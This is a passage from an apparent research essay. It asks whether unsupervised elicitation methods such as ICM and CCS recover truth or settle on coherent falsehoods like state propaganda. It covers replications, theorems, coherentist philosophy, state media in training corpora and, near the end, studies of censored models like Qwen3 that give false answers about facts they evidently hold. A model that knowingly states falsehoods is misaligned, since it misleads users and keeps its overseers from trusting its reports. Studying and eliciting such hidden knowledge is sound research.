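The follow-up by Shrivastava and colleagues casts doubt on that. They tested parts of the method in combinations that need less compute, none of which directly optimizes mutual predictability. For each combination, they measured how much it closed the gap between a base model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Prompts containing a couple of randomly labelled examples closed between 53 and 93 percent of the gap, depending on the dataset. Such examples give the model no information about which answers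 are right, but they show it what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

Bootstrapping closed much of what remained of the gap. The model first labelled some examples with no help. The researchers put eight of those guesses, half of them "True" and half "False", into a prompt and had the model label a fresh batch. They then used 128 of the new labels in a final prompt for the test questions. This closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap when they applied the consistency rules to the labels after each round. The equivalent procedure for fine-tuning closed 91 to 99 percent. Favouring the most confident guesses added little.

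Canavan and colleagues, an overlapping team, say bootstrapped labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce. ICM has to predict every existing label again each time it considers a new one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Bootstrapping may still reward mutual predictability indirectly, since it chooses each new label by conditioning on earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the two techniques as related and calls the whole training process semi-supervised.

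In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up work said they had grown "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the project, thought the consistency rules and the words that name the task, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", mattered more. Both suggestions fit the four statements about honesty, where the rules leave only a few possible keys and the choice among them depends largely on the meaning of one word.

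Attempts to replicate ICM have also gone badly. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with the original settings, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search finished 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked near 65 percent and drifted down to 60. They say that other researchers had similar trouble. Someone with the correct answers could stop the search when accuracy peaked, but ICM is meant for people who do not have them.

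They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which may have lowered the untrained model's scores and made the gap look wider than it was. The simple methods fell behind correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on correct labels then improved scores by around 10 points, while training on unsupervised labels mostly gave no improvement or made scores collapse toward chance. Presumably a large set of correct labels teaches a model new things, whereas its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. Nobody has reported how ICM itself performs at that size.

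### Weak judges and hostile judges

Even with these caveats, the experiments show that a model can do better than the judge who would otherwise have trained it, which the case for consistency methods requires. Llama did better when trained on its own labels than on individual raters' labels for Alpaca, and better than when trained on GPT-4o's labels on all four tasks. GPT-4o's labels for Alpaca were about as useful as the human ones, and the researchers suspect that the human data in its post-training limits its ability to judge helpfulness. Replacing captured raters with a chatbot that learned from similar raters could therefore leave the problem unsolved. Developers who have reason to distrust their raters may be able to drop them without losing much accuracy, at least on tasks whose concepts the base model has already partly learned.

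None of these judges was hostile, though. The annotators who guessed bloggers' gender had no position to defend, and the Alpaca raters were at worst careless. Careless mistakes are scattered, so finding one of a rater's mistakes does little to help you predict the next. A set of labels full of scattered mistakes therefore scores badly on mutual predictability, and ICM is well suited to avoiding it.

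A party's mistakes follow a rule, so a model that has seen ten labels crediting the government with every good harvest and blaming saboteurs for every bad one can predict the eleventh. If the model's training corpus contained enough of the party's newspapers, the party's labels might be as predictable as the true ones, and they could be free of any contradictions that the simple rules would catch. The search would then not favor the true labels, even though no official had supplied a label.

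No ICM experiment has tested a case where the search could find such a rival answer key. The researchers did show that the method cannot discover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that one person's whim will not leak into the labels. But that reassurance does not extend to a ruling party's account of a famine when every textbook in the country repeats it. Shrivastava and colleagues, who were not writing about politics, warn that their simple techniques may fail wherever "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

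## The objection that coherent falsehoods pass the same test

CCS and ICM look for answers that fit together, and false answers can fit together too. If a ministry's false account of a famine is as consistent as the true one, these methods may select it even if the ministry has corrupted no raters. Farquhar and colleagues stated this objection most precisely, in two proofs about CCS. Philosophers have argued over the same problem for more than a century, because some of them hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together.

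### Two theorems about CCS

CCS trains a probe to give the two halves of a contrast pair confident, opposite probabilities. According to the first theorem that Farquhar and colleagues proved, any yes-no feature of the questions can do this perfectly. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. Then

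consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The averaged prediction is h itself, so this probe answers every question by counting letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. The rule h could equally be "whatever the ministry would answer".

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. If a probe gives 0.9 for the "Yes" version of the cat question and 0.2 for the "No" version, subtracting each number from 1 flips the answer but leaves the consistency loss unchanged. The symmetric confidence loss, which measures how close the nearest output comes to either 0 or 1, also stays the same. One can do this to some questions and leave the others alone, so for any probe and any answer key, there is a probe with the same loss that produces that key. This includes a key that reverses only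 the answers about the famine, which would be much harder to notice than one that reverses every answer.

Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that the simple probe CCS uses can take that form or that training would find it. A CCS probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so it cannot apply an arbitrary rule to the text. But an activation can contain thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred questions, some set of weights will generally fit almost any answer key. With many more questions than numbers, most answer keys can't be fit by any set of weights.

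The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these will favour truth. In their experiments, the probe often tracked an opinion planted in the prompt instead. The theorems refute one argument for CCS, that a low loss is itself a sign of truth. Whether truth is usually prominent enough for training to find it anyway is an empirical question that the theorems leave open.

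Burns had already suggested a way around the problem in 2022. If only a few features in a model look like truth, a researcher could list them and pick the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of "different political groups, different superstitions, different cultures", as well as those of famous people. They expect the same problem in future methods with stricter consistency requirements, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy those too. Even with a short list, someone would have to judge which feature represents the model's own knowledge.

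### Counting the keys that survive

Ten yes-no questions give twenty statements, one for each answer and one for its negation. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to label these statements true or false. Requiring exactly one statement in each pair to be true eliminates more than 99.9 percent of the labelings and leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Of these, 1,023 contain at least one error, including one that labels every statement incorrectly.

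Rules that connect different questions remove more. Consider three claims about a province:

- A: The army took the whole harvest.
- B: People starved.
- C: Everyone had enough to eat.

Suppose that if A is true then B is true, and that B and C cannot both be true. Four of the eight possible answer keys satisfy both rules.

| A | B | C | The account |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | The army took the harvest and people starved. |
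| False | True | False | People starved, but the army had not taken the harvest. |
| False | False | True | The army left food behind and everyone had enough. |
| False | False | False | Nobody starved, though some people went short. |

If the first account is true, a government might give the third while it can still hide the deaths and the second once it can't. Neither contains a contradiction. Adding a rule that at least one of B and C must be true would remove the fourth account but leave both of the government's accounts.

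Adding correct rules can eliminate false answer keys but never the true one. However, a set of rules leaves exactly one key only if the rules together imply the answer to every question, in which case whoever wrote them has supplied an answer key in another form. The simple rules in CCS and ICM are far too weak to do this, which is why their developers could describe the methods as label-free, and also why something else has to choose among the remaining keys.

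### The philosophers' version

Bertrand Russell made much the same objection in the early twentieth century to the theory that truth consists in coherence. He saw no reason to think that only one coherent body of beliefs is possible. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past that fits everything we know and still differs from what happened. He added that scientists often have two or more hypotheses that account for all the known facts, and may never find a fact that rules one out.

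Russell's best-known example was that one could coherently imagine Bishop William Stubbs dying on the gallows. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine replies that such a belief could not enter a properly coherent system, since the person who held it would know they had imagined it. This is a fair reply for people, who sometimes know when they are making things up, but it works much less well for language models. A fabricated newspaper report reaches a model as ordinary text, often with nothing to mark it as invented.

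CCS and ICM use coherence as a sign of truth and don't require anyone to define truth as coherence. This puts them closer to a coherence theory of justification, which holds that a belief deserves acceptance because it fits with one's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two objections to this theory. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the world outside them. The alternative-systems objection is Russell's point that for any coherent system there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it.

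Brand Blanshard, who defended coherence, accepted a version of this objection in 1939. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, he argued that if truth means matching objective facts, nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs will match them. He concluded that truth must itself consist in coherence, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether people starved.

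Laurence BonJour gave the most relevant reply in 1985. Some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that they occur to a person without being inferred from anything, as when you look up and find that it is raining. BonJour required a coherent system to keep taking in such beliefs. An invented system should soon run into observations that don't fit. If a system stays coherent for a long time as observations keep arriving, he argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

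Neither CCS nor ICM meets that condition. The model's training ends before the search begins, and no observations arrive during the search. In place of observations, the model has its corpus, which other people wrote and selected. A different version could keep adding new documents from sources outside a party's control and check whether the old labels still fit. BonJour's argument would support that version better, though that version would depend on the sources as well as on coherence.

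### Why agreement needs independent witnesses

C. I. Lewis, writing in 1946, compared coherence to testimony in court, where several statements can lead to a verdict that none of them would support alone. The comparison is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says it is true. The probability rises to 70 percent. A second witness of the same quality, who has never spoken to the first, agrees. If the claim is true, both say so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is false, both wrongly say it is true with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability of the claim is now

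0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 70 percent, even if a hundred more do the same.

The reliability of the witnesses matters as much as their independence. If two independent witnesses are each right half the time, the claim's probability stays at 50 percent even when they agree. If each is right only 30 percent of the time, their agreement lowers it to 16 percent. Lewis therefore held that reports need some credibility of their own before agreement can strengthen them. BonJour thought that coherence could justify reports with no initial credibility, but the arithmetic contradicts this, at least for independent witnesses of this simple kind.

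A thousand newspapers in a corpus that reprint one press release provide no more evidence than a single witness, but a method that rewards predictability will score them above a thousand honest reporters. Two independent witnesses who are each right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions agree on only 58 percent of them (0.49 + 0.09), so one witness's answers are a poor guide to the other's. A witness who copies another agrees every time. Coherence is misleading in this respect, because the reports that are easiest to predict from one another add the least information.

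Later researchers asked whether a more coherent set of claims is at least more probable, all else being equal. Olsson writes in *Bayesian Epistemology* that using probability has clarified how coherence relates to truth. The results were mostly unfavorable to coherentists. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no ranking of sets by how well their claims fit together can always put the more believable set first. Olsson proved a related result in 2005.

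This can happen, for example, with two hypothetical stories that each contain three claims and have a 10 percent chance of being entirely true. The first story has a 90 percent chance of containing exactly two false claims. The second has a 20 percent chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70 percent chance of being entirely false. For each story, three independent witnesses confirm one claim each.

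| Reliability of each witness | First story wholly true | Second story wholly true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 60% | 20% | 23% |

The first story is more believable than the second when the witnesses are good, but less believable when they are poor. How well each story's claims fit together doesn't depend on the witnesses, so a measure based only on that fit cannot rank the two stories correctly in both cases.

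The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most influential coherence theorists end up giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Coherence can then strengthen a belief that already has a little support, even if it cannot provide that initial support. Russell similarly conceded that coherence is an important test of truth once a certain amount of truth is known. A base model trained on a broad and mostly honest corpus plausibly meets that condition for many subjects, and the good results on school mathematics fit this view.

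### Truth and ideology under mutual predictability

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* offers mutual predictability as its reply to Farquhar and colleagues. It suggests that this term probably enforces complicated, probabilistic kinds of consistency that no short list of logical rules could capture.

Mutual predictability closely resembles Lewis's definition of coherence, which he called congruence and which requires each statement in a set to become more probable given all the others. But ICM adds up how probable each label is given the others, without checking whether the others raised that probability. Labels can therefore score well because they follow an easy pattern, even if they don't support one another in any interesting way, which is why a key that marks everything "True" does so well.

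The reply succeeds against arbitrary features, because labels chosen by coin toss score badly. Most of the 1,023 wrong keys that respect negation are arbitrary in this way, and so are most of the features that the first theorem allows.

Political ideologies, however, are coherent. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that "constraint" holds a belief system together, by which he meant how well we can predict a person's other opinions once we know one of them. If a voter's view on taxes lets you guess their views on policing and abortion, the voter's opinions are highly constrained. Converse found little constraint in most of the public and much more among people who follow politics closely. His definition of constraint is nearly the same as mutual predictability, the term added to ICM to screen out false alternatives to the truth. An ideology in this sense would therefore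 score well on that term.

Suppose a model must label four claims about a governing party. The party's policies spoiled one harvest and improved another, while the weather caused one good harvest and one bad one. In its own account, the party takes credit for both good harvests and no blame for the bad ones. The example's probabilities are invented.

| Claim | True labels | Party-line labels |
|---|---|---|
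| The party's policies caused the good harvest in year 1 | False | True |
| The party's policies caused the bad harvest in year 2 | True | False |
| The party's policies caused the good harvest in year 3 | True | True |
| The party's policies caused the bad harvest in year 4 | False | False |
| Probability of each label, given the other three | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |
| ICM score with α = 50 | −71 | −21 |

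The party's account wins by about 50 points, and ICM's repairs would not change that, because there are no contradictions to repair.

The example shows one possible result, which different probabilities would reverse. Each probability depends on what the model has read about that harvest as well as on the pattern in the other labels. A model that had read good histories of year 2 might assign the party's label for it such a low probability that the true key scores higher. In arithmetic, the truth is also much more regular than any error a person is likely to make. The danger is greatest where a well-documented ideology gives a regular pattern of answers about irregular facts.

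Language models seem to have learned party lines that are more consistent than real people's opinions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models from three families the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents and had them answer as those people. They write that, in Converse's terms, the simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the answers.

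GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model, was the most extreme on all of these statistics. The excess correlation between issues remained even after the researchers adjusted the answers so that the total for each option matched the human totals. Bang and colleagues were studying simulated surveys, and their prompts told the model each person's party. ICM's prompt doesn't name a party, but it does contain a long list of labels. If most of those labels followed a party line, a model could probably recognise the party and continue in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

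### The cost of keeping a false account straight

Defenders of consistency methods can reasonably reply that a false account has to fit everything else people know, and each new question is another chance for it to fail. Someone who denies a famine must also explain the burial records, grain prices, railway timetables, letters and the number of children who started school six years later. The true account fits these records without adjustment because the events it describes produced them.

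Suppose each record has a 90 percent chance of fitting the false account as it stands. The chance that fifty independent records all fit is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. The liar can explain away each misfit, but every explanation is a new claim that has to fit the rest. A complete false account that is right about everything uncontroversial therefore looks like the truth plus a growing list of exceptions. A method that favoured accounts with shorter descriptions would increasingly favour the truth as the number of questions grew.

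This could give ICM a real asymmetry in favor of true labels. Its explicit rules would not connect a burial record with a grain price, but a base model has probably learned that famines raise both deaths and prices. Correct labels on the records would then make "there was no famine" harder to predict. For this to work, the question set must include the records, and the model must have learned from its training corpus what they imply. If the set has only four questions about harvests, false answers are easy to keep consistent.

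A false account can also include a single claim that explains away all the contrary evidence. The claim that saboteurs forged every inconvenient document, for example, covers all fifty records and any others that turn up later. This is a bad explanation because it would fit whatever the records contained. But ICM predicts labels, and "Is this document a forgery?" becomes very easy to label when the answer is always yes for documents that embarrass the party. The difficulty of keeping a false account consistent may therefore grow quickly at first and then stop growing, roughly as happens with a mature conspiracy theory.

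### Whether training favours truth over consistent error

A similar argument comes from the theory of how language models learn. A model that assigns high probability to a text can also be used to store that text in fewer bits, so training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. If a false system takes more bits to describe than the true one, training might favour the truth even when the corpus contains both equally often. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, and in the latest version withdrew several of his earlier claims for it.

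Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, so the wrong solutions agreed with one another.

Measuring the result turned out to be difficult. A common test asks whether the model finds the correct solution more probable than one particular wrong solution. Imagine a model with no preference that gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten possible errors. The correct solution would beat each error by 50 percent to 5 percent, although the model had only copied the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible errors added together:

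share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

A model that merely reproduces the corpus scores 50 percent on this measure.

A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 percent against random errors, a modest preference for truth that smaller models did not show on the same corpus. Against a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and it was closer to 50 when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with shares of roughly 55 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against a consistent false rule.

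He got a similar result with paragraphs from Wikipedia. When he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models ranked the true paragraph above the altered one in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

Krestnikov tested the claim that more complicated falsehoods do worse, and the results did not support it. The experiment used false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 separate constants. The correct solution's share should have risen with the number of constants, but in the 86-million-parameter model it fell from 55.6 percent with 1 constant to 51.9 percent with 4, 52.6 percent with 16 and 51.3 percent with 64. Predictability mattered more. In another experiment, which drew wrong answers from a fixed pool, the correct solution's share was 54.9 percent when the choice was random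 but 43.4 percent when a visible digit in the problem determined it. The second figure may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, and that answer still beat the particular error in the corpus.

The first of the four results on constants is an exception to the main finding, because a rule with one constant is also perfectly consistent, yet models still favored the truth. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, though the correct steps may have exposed the error, as the cost argument would predict. He also reports that a variant with chained verification steps made models rank correct solutions higher against a consistent false rule, but he did not check this with the summed measure.

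These experiments come closest to testing the objection directly, and they mostly support it. The models favored the truth over scattered errors, but usually not over errors that all came from a single rule. The experiments do not settle how hard it is to keep a lie consistent with other records, because a false multiplication rule in this corpus never had to agree with a grain price or a burial record, as a ministry's lies would. The models were also far smaller than the ones people use, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems.

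Frequency had a much larger effect than truth. When the consistent false solutions made up 60 percent of the corpus instead of half, the models preferred them in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent of the corpus, the models preferred them in 90 percent of pairs. A party that controls which documents enter the corpus could therefore promote its account more effectively by adding copies of it, or by removing the burial records, than by making it more coherent.

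## The view that it depends on which stage of training was captured

The third view is that ICM should recover facts that partisan post-training has suppressed, but not facts that censors kept out of the corpus. This is because ICM searches a base model, which has learned from the corpus but has not been influenced by the raters used in post-training.

The position is an inference from research on other questions. It relies on a theoretical account of why coherence improves accuracy, and on evidence from measurements of state media in training data and experiments on Chinese chatbots that give false answers about events they evidently have information about.

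### Coherence as the length of a description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* sets out a theory of how a model can become more accurate without feedback. It defines the coherence of an answer key as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole key. Leaving out the questions, which every term also depends on, this is

χ(y) = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

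The paper's example has two questions, about which sauce a person puts on burgers and which they dip French fries in. Suppose 30 percent of people use mayonnaise for both. The rest never use it and are split evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5 percent each. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35 percent against 30), and ketchup is more popular on fries. Someone who picked the most likely answer to each question separately could end up with mustard and ketchup, which has a coherence of log₂ 0.175 = −2.51. Mayonnaise for both is more coherent, at log₂ 0.3 = −1.74.

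Coherence also measures how compactly an answer key can be stored, because more probable text takes fewer bits. A message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The mayonnaise key takes 2 bits after rounding up, and the mustard and ketchup key takes 3. Searching for the most coherent key is therefore the same as searching for the one with the shortest description, in a code based on the probabilities the model assigns.

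ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The difference matters for propaganda, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a base model starts out 95 percent confident that a list of historical claims carries an honest historian's labels, and gives a 5 percent chance to a party's. The party's labels are so regular that the model, once it recognises them, gives each one a probability of 0.99. It gives each of the historian's labels 0.9, because real events are less tidy. For n claims, the joint probabilities are roughly

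historian: 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ

party: 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ.

With 10 claims, the historian's key is about seven times as probable as the party's, but from 31 claims onward the party's key is more probable. The model's initial doubt about the party lowers the score of the party's key only once, while the regularity of the party's labels raises it with every claim. Mutual predictability mostly omits the penalty for doubt, because the model has all the other labels in its prompt when it predicts each one. The theory's version of coherence is therefore somewhat safer than ICM's on short lists. On long lists, favoring the truth requires questions whose answers conflict with the party's account.

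### What the theorem requires

The theory treats coherence as a regularizer, a penalty that stops a learning method from choosing an overcomplicated explanation of the examples it has seen. Suppose there are trusted labels for N questions and none for the rest. A great many answer keys agree with all N labels and disagree about everything else. The method chooses the key with the highest value of

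accuracy on the labelled questions − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the key's description length in bits and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The square root also limits how far a key's accuracy on all the questions can differ from its accuracy on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labels and δ at 5 percent, the limit is 32 percentage points for a key that takes 100 bits to describe and 63 points for one that takes 400. A short key that fits the labels is a safer bet than a long one.

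But L depends on which model's expectations define the code, and the party's key would be very short under a model trained on party newspapers. The main theorem assumes a "data-generating distribution", the process that produces the correct answers, and gives a lower bound on the method's accuracy. The bound is highest when the model used to measure description length is as close as possible to that process. A model is close if its code needs few extra bits, on average, to write down the process's answers. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample.

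The theorem makes three demanding assumptions. The labelled questions must be a random sample. The order of the answers must not affect the joint probability the model assigns them, which is only roughly true of prompting and training. Finally, log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length, so for a 100-bit key, δ must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The guarantee therefore concerns extraordinarily unlucky samples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* acknowledges this and notes that a method with the best lower bound need not be the best method. The researchers did not compare coherence with other regularizers.

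The theorem is a mathematical version of the third position, and its most important term for political capture is the data-generating distribution. An answer counts as accurate if it matches what the data-generating process produces, even if that process is dishonest. If a ministry writes both the corpus and the trusted labels, the theorem still applies, but it guarantees agreement with the ministry. If the ministry writes the corpus but the labels are honest, the distance between the two weakens the guarantee. Raters who work on the model after pretraining don't affect the calculation unless someone uses the post-trained model to measure coherence.

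ICM has no trusted labels, so N is zero and the theorem doesn't cover it. The paper's answer is that the labels are already in the model, in the form of the text it learned from. By the rules of probability,

coherence of new answers given the corpus + coherence of the corpus = coherence of new answers + coherence of the corpus given the new answers.

The corpus is fixed, so its own coherence on the left never changes. A search that raises the first term therefore also raises the total on the right, which favours answers that are simple in themselves and make the corpus easy to predict. If the corpus is uncensored, "nobody starved" makes the burial records surprising, so the false key loses points. But if a ministry has removed those records and kept the cheerful harvest reports, the true key loses points because "people starved" makes the reports surprising.

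The researchers conjecture that, for large samples, maximizing coherence alone gives the same result as the full method with labels, provided there are roughly as many unlabelled questions as there were training examples of the same kind. Their argument relies on two approximations they have not proved, and they use it only for intuition. They also warn that questions on a narrow subject can easily outnumber the relevant training examples, and that the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. A famine that censors have nearly erased from the corpus would be such a subject.

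The paper argues that a search for coherence would not simply find a conspiracy theory, because most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data. It leaves open whether the data always support one set of beliefs best. The argument is reasonable for an uncensored corpus, but a censor would change the pretraining data it relies on.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that lies are often inconsistent with each other when nobody has planned them as a system. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read them one at a time, but the honest solutions' probabilities rose more when it read them together. However, the prompt asked only for incorrect but convincing solutions, which is an easier task than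 applying one false rule to every problem. Krestnikov's small models, trained on falsehoods that did follow one rule, usually showed no preference for the truth.

### State media in the training data

The protection the third position offers depends on how far real corpora are captured. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese government writing from the web into commercial chatbots. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents.

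More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies. The count is probably too low, because it includes only some state-directed text. It also leaves out what censors deleted, which may matter more to a method that relies on conflicting evidence.

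Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorized text. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the model's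 answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two corpora also moved the answers in that direction, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

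This is the best evidence for the pessimistic half of the third position. Ordinary post-training did not remove the slant, and a search for coherent answers in such a model would start from expectations shaped by the scripted articles. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the scripted articles came last and all together, whereas a real corpus mixes such articles with everything else. The researchers say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

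The effect also depends on language. Training on the Chinese articles changed answers most in Chinese. It also changed answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese, and had some effect in English. In a separate test, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, all translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, but showed no preference when the questions were not about China. The gap was bigger for larger models. A language model used as the grader judged the Chinese answer more favourable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

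Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more a model's answers in the local language favoured its government, relative to answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so newer training methods have not removed it. This correlation could have other explanations, since people who live under censorship may write differently about their rulers even when the state doesn't script what they write. The Llama experiment makes the training data a more plausible cause, at least for China.

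In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for state media websites. They count both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose editorial line a government controls as state media.

| Language | Share of all pages from state media (%) | Controlled outlets' share of those pages (%) |
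|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

The first figure is 1.0 percent for Russian and 0.2 percent for Chinese. The Chinese figure is not directly comparable to the 1.64 percent in CulturaX, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which make up a small part of the copies. Their "controlled" category also combines governments that oppose one another. Since 2025 it has included the American agency that runs Radio Free Asia, so the controlled pages in Uyghur may not all take Beijing's side.

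State media made up 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The recent part of the rise is mostly due to other publishers, many of which now block the programs that collect web pages for training. Pages from independent broadcasters have fallen several-fold since 2024, while pages from controlled outlets have changed far less. A government can therefore gain a larger share of a corpus without publishing anything new.

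Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintended, because the articles were written to persuade human readers. If so, it is not quite ideological capture, which has to be deliberate. The effect on the base model is the same whether or not anyone intended it, and the researchers worry that governments will now start to seek it deliberately.

State media can also influence a chatbot's answers after training, when the system retrieves articles. Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted toward that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people asked AI systems about a country in its own language, 16.7 percent of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0 percent in English.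 Neither CCS nor ICM would correct this, since they work on the model, not the articles it retrieves.

### Falsehoods that post-training added

The optimistic half of the third position applies only to a model that learned the facts and then learned to hide them. Such a model is hard to identify because a company's location influences both its choice of training text and its moderation rules. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that outsiders have trouble separating the two. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) distinguish between bias that Chinese models inherit from their data and restrictions that companies add because the government requires them.

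*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that appear to be restricted in the second way. Qwen3, a family of models from China, often makes false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answers correctly when asked the same question again. Luck is very unlikely to explain the correct answers, so the model must still contain the information.

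The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their techniques and the other 90 for the test. The table shows average honesty scores from 0 to 100, based on how accurate and complete the answers are.

| Model | No technique | Plain text, no chat format | Example answers in the prompt | Training on general honesty |
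|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 | not tested |

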